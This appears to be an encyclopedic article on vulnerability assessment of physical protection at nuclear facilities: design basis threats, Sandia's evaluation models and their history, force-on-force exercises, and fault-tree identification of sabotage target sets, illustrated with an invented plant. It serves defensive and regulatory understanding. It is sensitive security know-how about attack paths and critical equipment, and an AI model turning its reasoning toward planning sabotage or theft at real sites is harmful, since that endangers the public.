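# Physical protection vulnerability assessment and force-on-force testing

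## What is a vulnerability assessment of physical protection?

A vulnerability assessment of physical protection is a structured analysis of whether the defences at a site with nuclear material or reactors would stop a specified attacker. Specialists treat the site's fences, sensors, walls, locks, procedures and armed guards as one physical protection system. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, developed much of the assessment method. *Physical Protection System Design* (Aragon, 2013), a set of Sandia slides, lists three questions that determine the requirements for such a system: what must the site protect, what must it protect against, and what level of protection is adequate? An assessment of any fence or guard force requires answers to all three, because the same defences may stop four lightly armed intruders but fail against a dozen trained ones.

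### Theft and sabotage

Planners guard against the theft of material that could go into a weapon and against sabotage that would release radiation at the site. US regulators call the weapon material strategic special nuclear material, which includes plutonium, uranium-233, and uranium enriched to 20 percent or more in uranium-235. To cause a release at a power reactor, a saboteur would have to destroy enough safety equipment to damage the fuel in the core or the spent fuel pool.

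Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor (2007) pointed out in *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* that a thief has to get in, take the material and get out again, whereas a saboteur may need only to get in. Suppose an attacker needs six minutes to get from the fence to the target room, two minutes in the room, and five minutes to carry a load back to the fence. Guards who arrive nine minutes after the attack begins are a minute too late to stop a saboteur but still have four minutes to catch a thief. A site can therefore stop a thief by holding the exits, and police may still recover the material outside. To stop a saboteur, guards have to keep the attacker from reaching the target, so the barriers and defended positions must stand in front of it.

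The harms a site must plan for depend on what it holds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear facilities, requires power plants to defend against sabotage. It requires two fuel plants that process weapon-usable material, one in Virginia and one in Tennessee, to defend against both sabotage and theft, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which covers 2025.

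Power plants are exempt from the theft requirement because of the state of their fuel. In *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that revised its threat description after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC argued that spent fuel is bulky, hot and so radioactive that it largely protects itself. The NRC extended this reasoning to a trial of fresh fuel containing plutonium at one power plant. Each assembly was more than 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds, and plutonium made up less than six percent of the fuel by weight. A thief would have needed a large quantity of fuel and an elaborate process to extract the plutonium, so the NRC waived several theft rules for that plant.

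### The design basis threat

The official answer to Aragon's second question is the design basis threat, which describes the numbers, equipment, knowledge and tactics of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Each state sets its own. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, regards nuclear security as a national responsibility. Its 2021 guide, *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, explains how a government can turn information about possible attackers into a design basis threat.

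The NRC has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. The general wording is public in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* on eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations. It describes attackers who have military training, are willing to "kill or be killed", and know which equipment to target. They may come as one group or several, through one entry point or many, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from someone inside. The regulation also lists vehicle bombs on land and water, a purely internal threat and a cyber attack. The wording for theft is almost the same as for sabotage. The NRC keeps the number of attackers and the specific weapons in restricted documents for people with clearance and a need to know.

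NRC staff chose the number of attackers by analysing group sizes in hundreds of terrorist attacks, including the rare very large ones. They compared the result with the few known attacks on protected facilities and with terrorist training manuals. This analysis was empirical, but the NRC then made a policy choice to set the threat at the largest adversary against which a private security force can reasonably be expected to defend. It said it did not intend a worst case, since nobody can list every conceivable attack.

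Of the 919 comments that the NRC received on its draft, about 820 asked for shields of steel beams and cables around reactors, or something similar, to stop an aircraft. The NRC refused. It reasoned that shooting down an aircraft takes military weapons and is therefore the job of the armed forces and the aviation authorities; plant owners had only to prepare measures to limit the damage. In engineering studies of a limited number of plants, it had found that a large airliner was unlikely to both damage the core and cause a release that could affect public health. Some commenters replied that if private guards cannot meet a threat, the government should take over the guarding. Others suspected that the NRC had really decided what to require of owners by cost, which the law forbids it to consider in deciding what protection is adequate. The NRC denied this and pointed to the legal limits on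 the weapons that private guards may carry. It also argued that federal troops inside a plant would split the chain of command in an emergency.

The NRC gave a reason in its reply for drawing the line where it did, but the line still depends on what the defender can do, and a plausible attack may lie beyond it. Sandia National Laboratories' *Security Effectiveness Analysis Overview* (2015) diagrams the same arrangement as a spectrum of threats from protesters to nation states. The site is responsible for threats up to the design basis threat, and the state for more serious attackers. The diagram also marks a region of "accepted risk".

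Nor does a design basis threat contain an estimate of how likely an attack is. The gap is easiest to see in the risk equation in Sandia National Laboratories' *Physical Protection 101* (2008), an introductory course written for biological laboratories. In simplified form it is

R = P₀ × (1 − P_E) × C

where P₀ is the probability of an attack, P_E the chance that the defences stop it, and C the consequence if they do not. The design basis threat supplies the attacker for whom analysts work out P_E, and leaves P₀ blank. The 2015 slides drop P₀ altogether and calculate risk on the assumption that the attack happens:

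R_C = [1 − (P_I × P_N)] × C

Here P_I is the chance that guards arrive in time, P_N is the chance that they then win, and P_E is the product of the two. In an example from Sandia National Laboratories, a target has a consequence value of 0.9. Defences that stop 78 percent of attacks leave a risk of about 0.2, and defences that stop 94 percent reduce it to about 0.05. These risk figures do not account for how often attacks occur. Whitehead and colleagues also warned against taking an absence of attacks as evidence that good defences had deterred them.

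### Sandia's design and evaluation process

Engineers at Sandia combined these pieces into a loop called the Design and Evaluation Process Outline, which starts with requirements. For a US nuclear power plant, Whitehead and colleagues defined these as high assurance that attackers matching the design basis threat will not cause significant core damage or sabotage the spent fuel.

The team then characterises the facility by recording where the boundary runs, how the buildings and floors are laid out, where people can enter, what staff do there, and how conditions change between operating states. With the threat defined, the team uses the plant's safety studies to identify targets. These include target sets, the smallest combinations of equipment or operator actions whose loss would probably cause severe damage to the fuel. Identifying targets saves money and effort, since no site can protect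 everything and the owner needs a short but complete list.

Assessors then examine the protection system, which has three functions: detection, delay and response. Under Sandia's definition, detection is complete only when a sensor has reacted, the signal has reached an operator, and the operator has judged that the alarm is real.

False calls from animals and weather therefore matter a good deal, because they use up the operator's attention. One remedy is to raise an alarm only when two different sensors react within a set time. Whitehead and colleagues gave the resulting rate of nuisance alarms, for sensors that trip independently and rarely, as

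NAR = (T / 60) × NAR₁ × NAR₂

with T in minutes and the rates per hour. If each sensor produces two nuisance alarms an hour and T is one minute, the pair produces one about every fifteen hours. The price is a lower chance of catching a real intruder. Two sensors that each notice 90 percent of crossings, independently of each other, will both notice only 81 percent.

Delay is the time that barriers, locks and distance add to the attackers' task. Only delay after detection counts, because guards do not set out until the attack is detected. Response consists of interruption, in which enough guards reach the right place in time, and neutralization, in which they stop the attackers.

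Once the system is designed, analysts trace the routes that an attacker could take and estimate P_I and P_N for each. If the estimates fall short of the requirement, the designers change the system and the analysts repeat the estimates. Sandia National Laboratories recommended seeking better detection early on the route, more delay late on the route, a faster response, or more guards with better weapons and tactics. The designers also look for mismatches within a layer, such as a window in a concrete wall, because an attacker will go through the window.

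A vulnerability assessment of an existing site follows the same process, except that the team describes the protection system already in place instead of designing one. The team then evaluates the system and proposes upgrades if it falls short.

The 2015 slides illustrate what the loop adds with an example. A building has an external door on the 28th floor, and the security officer wants to know whether it needs a lock. One expert may advise locking it and another may disagree. A company rule may require locks on external doors below the 20th floor, but this door is above that limit, and there is no reason to think the rule makes anyone safer. A stricter rule that each locked door withstand a hammer and crowbar for three minutes would have the same defect. Under Sandia's process, the officer goes back to ask what in the building needs protecting, from whom and how well, and then whether leaving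 the door unlocked changes the chance of stopping that attacker. This takes far more work and requires data that the officer may not have.

### Who carries it out

At civilian facilities in the United States, the company licensed to run the facility (the licensee) designs the defences and employs the guards, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines the threat and inspects the facility. The NRC carried out 162 security inspections in 2025, 18 of which included mock attacks. It plans to hand over more of this testing to licensees. After the inspection cycle that ends in 2028, it intends to observe a single exercise that the licensee conducts.

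The Department of Energy (DOE) owns the country's nuclear weapons laboratories and production plants. It sets its own threat policy for these sites and oversees their assessments. The DOE and NRC systems share a method. Engineers at Sandia, which works for DOE, wrote their 2007 manual for companies applying to the NRC for reactor licences.

The international reference point is the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), which advises governments on setting up and maintaining a national system of protection. According to Lackner's *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* (2025), the IAEA first issued such recommendations in 1972, and the 2011 text is the fifth revision of a document from 1975. The recommendations do not bind states, though many write them into national rules. IAEA advisory teams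 have carried out more than 100 review missions since 1996. The IAEA is now preparing a sixth revision. In *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026), the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group, urged the drafters to define what protection should achieve and leave the choice of methods to each state.

### Paper, computer, component and live tests

Analysis on paper can cover every route that the analysts can think of. It includes timelines, path calculations and tabletop drills, in which people talk through an attack using a model or plan of the site. If guards need six minutes to arrive after an alarm and the attackers need only four to finish, the plan fails, and no staged attack is needed to show it. The results are only as reliable as the inputs, such as the evidence that a door will delay attackers for three minutes.

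Component tests supply that evidence. Testers cross a sensor line repeatedly, or time how long a barrier holds against the tools that the design basis threat allows. If a sensor catches 18 of 20 crossings, analysts can enter a detection probability near 0.9, but only for that way of crossing, in that weather and on that ground. Whitehead and colleagues listed topography, vegetation, wildlife and soil among the factors that affect an outdoor sensor's performance. A site that passes every component test can also still lose to an attacker if its guards go to the wrong building.

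Computer simulation is most useful for the fight between guards and attackers. Sandia National Laboratories defined P_N as the number of engagements the guards win divided by the number fought, all from the same starting conditions. A computer can run the same battle a thousand times, which no guard force can do. However, the simulation relies on assumptions about who hits whom at what range and how people behave under fire, and Aragon described neutralization as very difficult to measure by any means.

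Force-on-force exercises are live exercises in which a mock adversary force and the site's guards fight with simulated weapons. They can reveal failures that a calculation leaves out, such as a garbled radio call, a blocked line of sight, or a guard who misunderstands the plan. The NRC considers them the most realistic evaluation short of a real attack. In 2025, each site had one inspection every three years, consisting of two exercises. If the two exercises were independent, a site with a 60 percent chance of winning each one would win both 36 percent of the time, and a site with a 90 percent chance would win both 81 percent of the time. Two wins are therefore weak evidence about P_N. Two exercises can still serve the NRC's more modest stated purpose, which is to find significant deficiencies in the way a site plans to defend itself.

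## How did the method arise in the 1970s?

At the start of the 1970s, owners of weapon-usable nuclear material in the United States relied mainly on guards, locked gates and lists of required equipment. Safeguards had long been a low priority for the government and the public, according to *Control of Proliferation*, a chapter in a 1977 report by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress. In his 1974 book *The Curve of Binding Energy*, John McPhee wrote that most professionals in the nuclear industry saw little to worry about, because they thought almost nobody could build a bomb without repeating the Manhattan Project.

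### The fear of theft by a small group

Theodore Taylor, the physicist at the centre of McPhee's book and a former nuclear weapons designer, disagreed. In *Nuclear theft*, a study for the Ford Foundation, he and the lawyer Mason Willrich argued that a small group with stolen material could threaten many lives and the social order of a country (Willrich and Taylor, 1974). In April 1974, a team led by David Rosenbaum reported to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, that its protection rules were inadequate. On this view, the hard part of making a crude bomb was getting the plutonium. The industry planned to separate large amounts of it from spent fuel and put it into new fuel.

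Terrorism made the argument more urgent. *The Non-State Adversary*, another chapter of the 1977 report, put deaths in international terrorist incidents since 1968 at about 1,000. Nuclear incidents had been much less serious. Between 1969 and 1975 the AEC and its successor recorded 288 threats or violent incidents at US sites and offices connected with nuclear work. Of these, 240 were bomb threats and only 12 were break-ins or other breaches of security. None of the known incidents gave evidence that a group had tried to get plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

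Some experts took comfort from this. They argued that mass murder would cost terrorists their sympathisers, and that no single terrorist incident in the previous 50 years had killed more than 150 people. The chapter argued that this record was a poor guide to the future because it came from a period with few reactors and little plutonium in commerce. It also judged that some clever and competent groups could possibly build a crude bomb. Planners therefore took the threat seriously but had almost no data on how often it would occur.

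### Counting attackers and guards

Congress split the AEC in 1974. The NRC took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy, took over the laboratories and weapons plants. In early 1976 the two agencies reviewed 15 licensed facilities that held significant amounts of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. They tested each against one insider in any position, and against three well-armed, well-trained outsiders who might have one insider's help. Eight of the 15 facilities were adequate against both threats.

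A dispute followed over whether three outsiders were too few. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, cited studies in which consultants had suggested 6 to 8 attackers, or 12 to 15, including two or three insiders. It petitioned the NRC to send federal marshals to the sites. The NRC refused, but in February 1977 it raised the assumed threat to several outsiders with automatic rifles, recoilless rifles and high explosives, working with two or more insiders. It also ordered larger guard forces.

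Researchers at the RAND Corporation studied comparable non-nuclear crimes and found that groups of three to six were common. They warned against treating this as a limit, because robbers and terrorists had brought as many people as they thought the job needed. The figures therefore reflected the defences they had faced, and a better-defended target might attract a larger group. RAND's studies suggested planning for from seven or eight to about 15 attackers. *Control of Proliferation* described any such number as a matter of judgement.

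The same chapter objected to choosing a number of attackers and then calculating the number of guards from an equation. Armed robbers seldom storm a building. They use deception to get close before they show their weapons, and extra guards at the gate may not help much against that. The chapter recommended designing the whole system for the particular site and then having experts try to devise attacks to defeat it.

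An inspector also could not use a checklist to compare the benefit of a thicker door with that of a second sensor, or to tell whether the alarm would sound early enough for guards to respond. Both required calculating how the parts of the system worked together.

### EASI: one path, on a pocket calculator

Sandia's New Mexico site got its first perimeter detection system in 1949, according to slides by Sandia (2024). By 1974, Sandia was also working on models for evaluating whole protection systems, and the NRC became the main sponsor of this work. *Physical security system effectiveness evaluation, a status report*, a 1975 Sandia paper, had the modest aim of ranking protection systems against postulated threats.

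Harold Bennett's Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption (EASI) calculates the probability that guards will reach attackers on a particular path before the attackers finish. The analyst supplies the chance of detection at each point, the chance that the alarm reaches the guards, the delay from each barrier, and the guards' response time. Bennett (1977) noted in *EASI* that the method could run on a hand-held programmable calculator, and Sasser (1977) adapted it for three Hewlett-Packard models in *EASI on the HP-25, HP-65, and HP-67*. Bennett's main report, SAND76-0500, appeared in January 1977 and his user's guide, SAND77-0082, in June.

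Saul Levine, the NRC's research director, described EASI's omissions when he sent his colleagues a later version with computer graphics. Levine (1978) explained in *Research Information Letter No. 23 "EASI" Adversary Sequence Evaluation Model* that the method assumes the guards are strong enough at least to hold the attackers until more help comes. Analysts had to work out the necessary size of the force by other means, choose the attackers' path, and make sure the numbers matched the real site. No automated data bank existed, although Bennett's guide had appendices on barrier tests and intrusion sensors. In June 1978 the NRC sent a fuller reference, Sandia's *The Barrier Technology Handbook*, to every company that held or sought a power reactor licence.

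### FESEM and ISEM: simulated attacks

Two larger programs simulated combat between attackers and guards, which EASI had left out. The Forcible Entry Safeguards Effectiveness Model, or FESEM (SAND77-1367, November 1977), estimated how often outsiders using force would succeed along an assumed path. It was a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer runs the same scenario many times with random variation and counts the results. The analyst entered the barriers, alarms, communications and guard forces, along with limits on the attackers' attributes. For each run, the program chose those attributes at random within the limits. If the attackers won a battle, they continued towards the target until they finished or more guards arrived.

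In *Research Information Letter No. 24 "FESEM" Adversary Sequence Evaluation Model* (1978), Levine wrote that each scenario was usually simulated 500 to 1,000 times. If the defenders win 80 percent of 1,000 independent runs, the statistical error is only about 1.3 percentage points. That precision applies only to the simulated site, and extra runs do not correct a wrong barrier time or an unrealistic attacker. Sandia had used FESEM to assess 21 ERDA facilities, with detailed studies at six.

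The Insider Safeguards Effectiveness Model, or ISEM (SAND77-0043, also November 1977), dealt with people who already had access. Analysts used it to estimate whether one adversary could complete a set path after colleagues had secretly tampered with the alarms. It needed data on areas, doors and sensors, on which employees and guards had access to what, and on how guards would deploy. In *"ISEM" Adversary Sequence Evaluation Model*, Budnitz, who succeeded Levine, told NRC officials that ISEM simplified the problem by assuming that only one insider could use force, that each attempt at tampering was independent of the others, and that guards always judged an alarm correctly. He called ISEM a first-generation model and recommended it as an aid only until better ones were ready.

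### SAFE: from blueprint to result

*Safeguards Methodology Development History*, by Chapman, Bennett and colleagues, reports two complaints from users of FESEM and ISEM. Success against one scenario implied little about the site as a whole, and the tactics within each scenario were too crude. Adding detail would help with the second complaint but make the first worse, because detailed scenarios take longer to prepare and run, so analysts could test fewer of them. One FESEM run took about 0.2 seconds of processor time, so 1,000 runs on each of 200 paths would have taken about 11 hours, not including the analyst's time.

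Sandia therefore built two kinds of tool. One, SAFE, covered the whole site. *Safeguards Automated Facility Evaluation (SAFE) Methodology* (Chapman, Grady and colleagues, 1978, SAND78-0378) describes its procedure, which begins with a blueprint. The analyst marks the targets, barriers, ways through and sensors, and converts the drawing into a network. Each node is an access point or a target, with a detection probability and an average penetration time, and lines between nodes represent possible movement. A search program then finds the most dangerous routes, such as those with the lowest chance of detection while guards can still arrive in time.

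EASI calculated the probability of interruption for each of these routes. A second short calculation, the Brief Adversary Threat Loss Estimator (BATLE), estimated the probability that the guards would win. Its inputs included weapons, distance, cover, how recently the guards had trained, and when reinforcements would arrive on each side. SAFE multiplied the two probabilities and listed how often each node appeared among the worst routes, which showed the designer where an upgrade might help most. The designer could then change the layout and run the procedure again.

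SAFE used formulas instead of repeated simulation, which let it cover many paths but with little detail about what people do. The other new tools modelled tactics. In the Fixed-Site Neutralization Model (SAND79-0063, January 1979), simulated individuals could move, shoot, observe, surrender and remember what they had seen or heard by radio. Chapman and Engi, in *Safeguards Network Analysis Procedure (SNAP)*, presented a simulation language in which the analyst wrote out the decisions of guards and attackers. Sandia advised analysts to use SAFE to find the weak routes, study those routes in SNAP, and treat the output of either tool as one input to a broader judgement.

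### Borrowed mathematics and an attacker who chooses

Most of the mathematics came from other fields. *Reactor Safeguards System Assessment and Design* (Varnado, Ericson and colleagues, 1978) brought together people from Sandia's reactor analysis, safeguards and numerical mathematics divisions. Fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, came from reliability engineering. SAFE's analysts used them to find the equipment a saboteur would want to destroy. The idea of treating protection as a chain of components, each with its own chance of working, came from the same field. If a sensor detects an intruder 90 percent of the time, and the operator's assessment and the radio call each succeed 95 percent of the time, then the guards get a correct warning about 81 percent of the time, provided the failures are independent. The methods for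 finding shortest paths and simulating events in sequence came from operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics.

The analogy with reliability fails because attackers make choices. An engineer can count how often a pump fails, but an attacker can wait for a day when the backup is out of service. *Control of Proliferation* reports that ERDA's designers considered the strategy and performance of attackers and guards very difficult to predict. The specialists who built the assessment models insisted that their results were qualitative, even though the programs printed probabilities.

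The models dealt with this difficulty in different ways, though all of them assumed that an attack would take place. FESEM drew the attacker's attributes at random, so its results were averages over a population that the analyst had made up. SAFE assumed that the attacker would take the best route, so it needed no probability for each route. This better describes an intelligent, well-informed opponent, but the analyst still had to supply the opponent's speed and skill. ERDA's designers also tried to reduce the difficulty by favouring thick barriers and protected positions that would delay any attacker until the police came, regardless of the attacker's skill or the guards' bravery.

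### The upgrade rule of 1979

Levine had suggested EASI to his colleagues as an aid in writing performance-oriented regulations. *Guideline for the Development of a Methodology for Measuring Level of Effectiveness* (Haberman, 1978), a MITRE Corporation study for the NRC, likewise proposed measuring sites against standard threat levels. In November 1979 the NRC adopted the Physical Protection Upgrade Rule for facilities and shipments with at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, or 2 kilograms of plutonium or uranium-233. The rule tied protection to a design basis threat and listed capabilities each site needed, such as keeping unauthorised people out of areas with the material, confirming the type and amount of any material leaving, and impeding attackers until outside help arrived.

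The NRC's rule specified barriers, alarms and guard arrangements as well as capabilities, though the agency could accept alternatives that served equally well. The rule required "high assurance" but set no minimum probability of interrupting attackers or winning the fight, which was prudent given what the modellers had said about their own numbers. Inspectors still had to decide whether a particular set of locks and patrols amounted to a capability. Sandia hired consultants to develop an evaluation procedure that broke each capability into parts and combined the parts' ratings into an overall result.

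### From mainframe to desktop

The early insider models in particular took too long to be much use to a site's security planners. Cheaper computers and simpler inputs made the methods practical for them. *PC EASI*, a Sandia version of EASI for the IBM personal computer, had menus and required little computing experience. SAVI (Systematic Analysis of Vulnerability to Intrusion) extended the calculation to every path in a model of the site. It used an adversary sequence diagram, a chart of the layers around a target and the ways through each, instead of SAFE's digitised blueprint. The user filled in the diagram, then chose a threat and a guard response time. The program calculated the probability of interruption for each path and suggested upgrades.

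Sandia and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, another US weapons laboratory, then developed ASSESS, the Analytic System and Software for Evaluating Safeguards and Security. In its module for insiders, the user described each type of employee by access and authority and drew on a built-in database. By 2004 analysts were running ASSESS on a facility about every six months, according to *Dynamic vulnerability assessment*, a Sandia project summary. Successors such as ATLAS, the Adversary Time-line Analysis System, were in development.

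Like the 1970s models, these programs used a path, delay times and detection probabilities, and assumed that the site stays as the analyst described it. The 2004 summary noted that sensors fail or go down for maintenance, that guard numbers change, and that attackers who study a site may wait for a day when security is weaker. Sandia's project examined whether software could monitor the security system and repeat the analysis each time something changed.

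## How do planners decide what must be protected?

Programs such as SAFE and SAVI searched for the weakest route to a target, but the analyst had to supply the target. For theft, the site's inventory of material largely identifies the targets. Sabotage targets are harder to identify, because an attacker can damage a reactor core by destroying equipment that keeps the fuel cool, and that equipment may be in a room that holds nothing radioactive.

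The NRC at first treated nearly all safety equipment as vital. Varnado and Whitehead (2008), in *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees*, recalled that an early guideline referred owners to the list of equipment that needed protection against earthquakes, and that reviewers applied the guideline inconsistently. The NRC then paid for research into a systematic way to produce a shorter list. Varnado and Haarman (1980), in *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants*, reported that analysts had already covered about 30 plants. Analysts covered the rest within a few years. The 2008 report, which Sandia wrote for the NRC, updates that method, which identifies vital areas, the rooms or zones that a site must keep attackers out of.

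### From a safety model to a sabotage model

Planners start with the consequence they must prevent, which at a US power reactor is significant core damage or sabotage of the spent fuel. For any other radioactive material on the site, Varnado and Whitehead tell the analyst to assume that all of it turns into breathable particles, ignore the guards and barriers, and compare the resulting dose with an NRC limit. If the dose is below the limit, the material needs no vital area.

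The UK government sets the threshold at a dose of 30 millisieverts to a hypothetical person at the site perimeter, according to *Material Categorisation and Vital Areas Identification* (2025), an introductory guide from the Safety Directors' Forum, a nuclear industry body. The IAEA's *Identification and Categorization of Sabotage Targets, and Identification of Vital Areas* (2024) uses two thresholds and leaves the figures to each state. A site should protect any equipment or material whose sabotage could cause a release above the lower threshold. If the release could exceed the higher threshold, the site should also place a minimum set of equipment inside vital areas. An attack that wrecks a turbine and closes the plant for a year meets none of these thresholds if the fuel stays intact and no radioactive material escapes.

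Analysts then need a model of how the consequence could occur. Reactor owners usually have one in their probabilistic risk assessment, the standard study of how likely a plant is to suffer a severe accident. It contains fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. The analyst keeps the logic of these trees but discards the probabilities, because an attacker can deliberately cause failures that would rarely happen by chance.

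Analysts also remove event-tree branches that don't affect whether the core is damaged. For example, the event tree for a large pipe break may cover whether emergency cooling starts, whether it keeps running, and whether the containment building holds. If cooling fails, the core is damaged whether or not the building holds, so the analyst removes the containment question. The analyst then puts the remaining branches into a fault tree, where an AND gate requires every input and an OR gate requires at least one.

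A fault tree for accidents still needs several changes before it can represent sabotage:

- "Pump fails to start" and "pump fails to run" become one event, "pump disabled", because an attacker does not care which happens.
- Analysts add acts that safety engineers left out as too unlikely, such as a breach of a thick pipe or tank.
- Human errors and maintenance outages come out, because the method does not assume that they coincide with an attack.
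- Each operator action either always happens or never happens, depending on whether it meets conditions described below.

Analysts wait until after this to remove acts beyond the capability of the design basis threat, so they can reuse the model when the government changes the threat.

Next, they replace each act with the places where someone could carry it out. A person might disable a pump either from inside the pump room or by cutting its cables two rooms away. Flooding, smoke and fire can also spread from neighbouring rooms. Varnado and Whitehead advised dividing the plant into the smallest areas that the site could practically wall off, lock and alarm, because planners can later merge areas without the new data they would need to split them.

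### Two pumps and a diesel generator

An invented plant shows the remaining steps. Its cooling needs pump A or pump B, and it needs power from the grid or from a diesel generator. Each item stands in its own place. If each name stands for the loss of that item, then

loss of cooling = (A AND B) OR (grid AND diesel)

The smallest combinations that make this expression true are {A, B} and {grid, diesel}. Reliability engineers call these minimal cut sets, and in a security assessment they are the target sets. Disabling pump A along with the grid and diesel would also stop the cooling, but the attacker would gain nothing from the extra step.

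The grid lies outside the fence, where site guards cannot defend it. Varnado and Whitehead therefore require analysts to assume that outside power fails when it best suits the attacker. Under that assumption, the second target set shrinks to {diesel}, and sabotage in one room is enough to stop the cooling.

To find what to guard, the analyst reverses the logic by swapping every AND with OR and reading each name as "guarded" instead of "lost":

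cooling survives = (A OR B) AND diesel

So guarding the diesel and either pump is enough. If the site guards the diesel and pump A, attackers can destroy pump B and cut the grid, but the diesel still drives pump A. In general, the guarded group must include at least one member of every target set. Sandia's manuals call such a group a protection set or a candidate vital area set.

The result can change when the analyst moves from equipment to rooms. Suppose pump A is in room 1, pump B in room 2 and the diesel in room 3, and the cables for both pumps run through room 4. An attacker can now stop pump A from room 1 or 4 and pump B from room 2 or 4. The expression for losing both pumps is

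(1 OR 4) AND (2 OR 4) = 4 OR (1 AND 2)

Room 4 has become a target set by itself, and the site has to guard three rooms instead of two.

Other changes to the invented plant have similar effects. Both pumps might draw water through one shared pipe. Operators might be able to open a valve by hand and let water flow to the core from a raised tank, without pumps or electricity. The diesel might have a small fuel tank that someone must refill during the emergency. The table assumes the grid has failed and, for simplicity, leaves out the cables.

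| What the model includes | Target sets | Smallest groups to guard |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps and diesel only | {A, B}; {diesel} | Diesel and one pump |
| A shared pipe | {A, B}; {diesel}; {pipe} | Diesel, pipe and one pump |
| A valve that operators open by hand | {A, B, valve}; {diesel, valve} | Valve alone, or diesel and one pump |
| A diesel tank that operators must refill | {A, B}; {diesel}; {refilling} | Diesel, refilling and one pump |

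If the analyst forgets the pipe, the site guards two places and leaves open a third from which an attacker can stop the cooling. If the analyst forgets the valve, the site is still safe but spends money guarding two places when one would do. Forgetting the refilling is also dangerous, and is perhaps the easiest of these mistakes to make, because a safety model can depend on someone doing a routine job without listing that job as a separate event. Under the IAEA guide, analysts should search the safety studies for such implicit assumptions.

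Crediting the valve has its own risk, because operators may not be able to reach it during a gunfight. Varnado and Whitehead allowed credit for an operator action only if staff have enough time, can enter the area, face no interference from the attackers, have the equipment ready, follow an approved procedure, and have trained for it under similar conditions. Guarding the valve therefore includes guarding the route to it. The IAEA likewise gives no credit for mobile equipment, such as a portable generator, until staff have confirmed that it is installed and has started.

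### Choosing among the possible groups

A real plant may have many groups of rooms, and protecting any one group would keep an attacker from completing any target set. Planners can choose between the groups based on cost and safety. Some rooms cost less to protect because they already have thick walls. Locks on a vital area can slow down operators in an emergency, and if the site drops its access controls to let them through, it may also let in an attacker who caused the emergency to get inside. Gunfire near delicate equipment may also cause the damage the attacker intended.

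The method does not assume that guarded equipment breaks down during an attack, so the equipment's reliability matters. In the invented plant, suppose pump A fails 1 percent of the times operators need it and the diesel fails 2 percent. If attackers destroy pump B and the grid fails, the plant loses cooling about 3 percent of the time, even if nobody enters a guarded room. Varnado and Whitehead suggested favouring groups with more reliable equipment. When guarded equipment is out for maintenance, the owner may have to protect its backup instead.

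The equipment that must be protected changes between full power, standby and refuelling. A site can redefine its vital areas for each operating state or protect one larger set of areas that covers every state. The larger set needs more guarding, but staff do not have to search a room for hidden devices and check its equipment before the room becomes a vital area again.

To make new plants easier to protect, the IAEA suggests putting backup equipment in a different vital area from the equipment it backs up, and keeping equipment with no safety role outside vital areas so that fewer people need access to them. Vital areas protect mainly against people who enter the site. Against drones, missiles and other attacks from beyond the fence, the IAEA relies more on the strength of the plant's structures and safety systems.

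### Theft targets

For theft, planners rank the material itself, without using a fault tree. The Safety Directors' Forum explains that under UK rules, the category depends on the type of material and the total quantity on the site. Planners rank plutonium, uranium-233, uranium-235 and other listed materials separately, and the site takes the highest category that any of them reaches. A site with a little plutonium in each of ten stores is categorised by the combined amount, even though a thief could not take it all at once.

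The form of the material also matters. UK law puts material in the lower of its two categories, regardless of quantity, if it gives off more than 1 gray of radiation per hour at one metre when unshielded, which is usually true only of spent fuel. The reasoning resembles the NRC's argument that spent fuel largely protects itself. Other radioactive material could be used in a dirty bomb but not a nuclear explosive, so planners rank it mainly by how harmful it is, and may count only the amount someone could plausibly steal at once.

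Theft and sabotage targets can overlap in one room. Fresh fuel containing plutonium may not release enough radiation to count as a sabotage target, but a thief might want it. Varnado and Whitehead therefore added any room that stores it to every candidate group of vital areas.

The IAEA and the UK use the term "vital area" differently, so international comparisons need some care. What the IAEA calls a vital area is a "high consequence vital area" in the UK. A UK "vital area" corresponds to the IAEA's less strict "protected area".

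### How inspectors review target sets

The NRC defines a target set by equipment and operator actions, whereas Varnado and Whitehead used the term for the rooms an attacker must visit. The NRC's definition also rules out relying on "extraordinary actions" to save the plant, so planners cannot remove a target set from the list by assuming that someone will improvise.

NRC inspectors examine target set identification during routine security inspections, along with access control, training and cyber security. The agency also uses the sets to judge whether the mock attackers in a live exercise have won. The NRC's *Target set Identification and Development for Nuclear Power Plants* gives detailed guidance on how a site should develop, document and re-evaluate its sets, and how it should credit operator actions. Both the 2019 edition and the 2024 draft revision are for official use only, according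 to the agency's list of guides, *Materials and Plant Protection (Division 5)*. The secrecy is understandable because a list of target sets would be very useful to an attacker, but it prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the guidance is.

Varnado and Whitehead described the records that a reviewer would need, including the fault trees, the tables linking equipment to rooms, and the analyst's reason for removing each event. An inspector can use these records to trace a pump from the safety study to a room. Finding a pipe that the safety study left out is much harder, because the records don't mention it.

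### When the list is incomplete

Such an omission affects every later step of the assessment. Analysts calculate paths only to listed targets, and mock attackers usually work from the same list. Suppose guards would stop 95 percent of attacks on each listed target, but nobody has listed the shared pipe or put a barrier in front of it. Analysts would report 95 percent effectiveness, even though an attacker who knows about the pipe may face little resistance. A complete list would matter even more under the NRC's 2026 proposal, which would relax some duties at plants where attackers could not achieve any target set.

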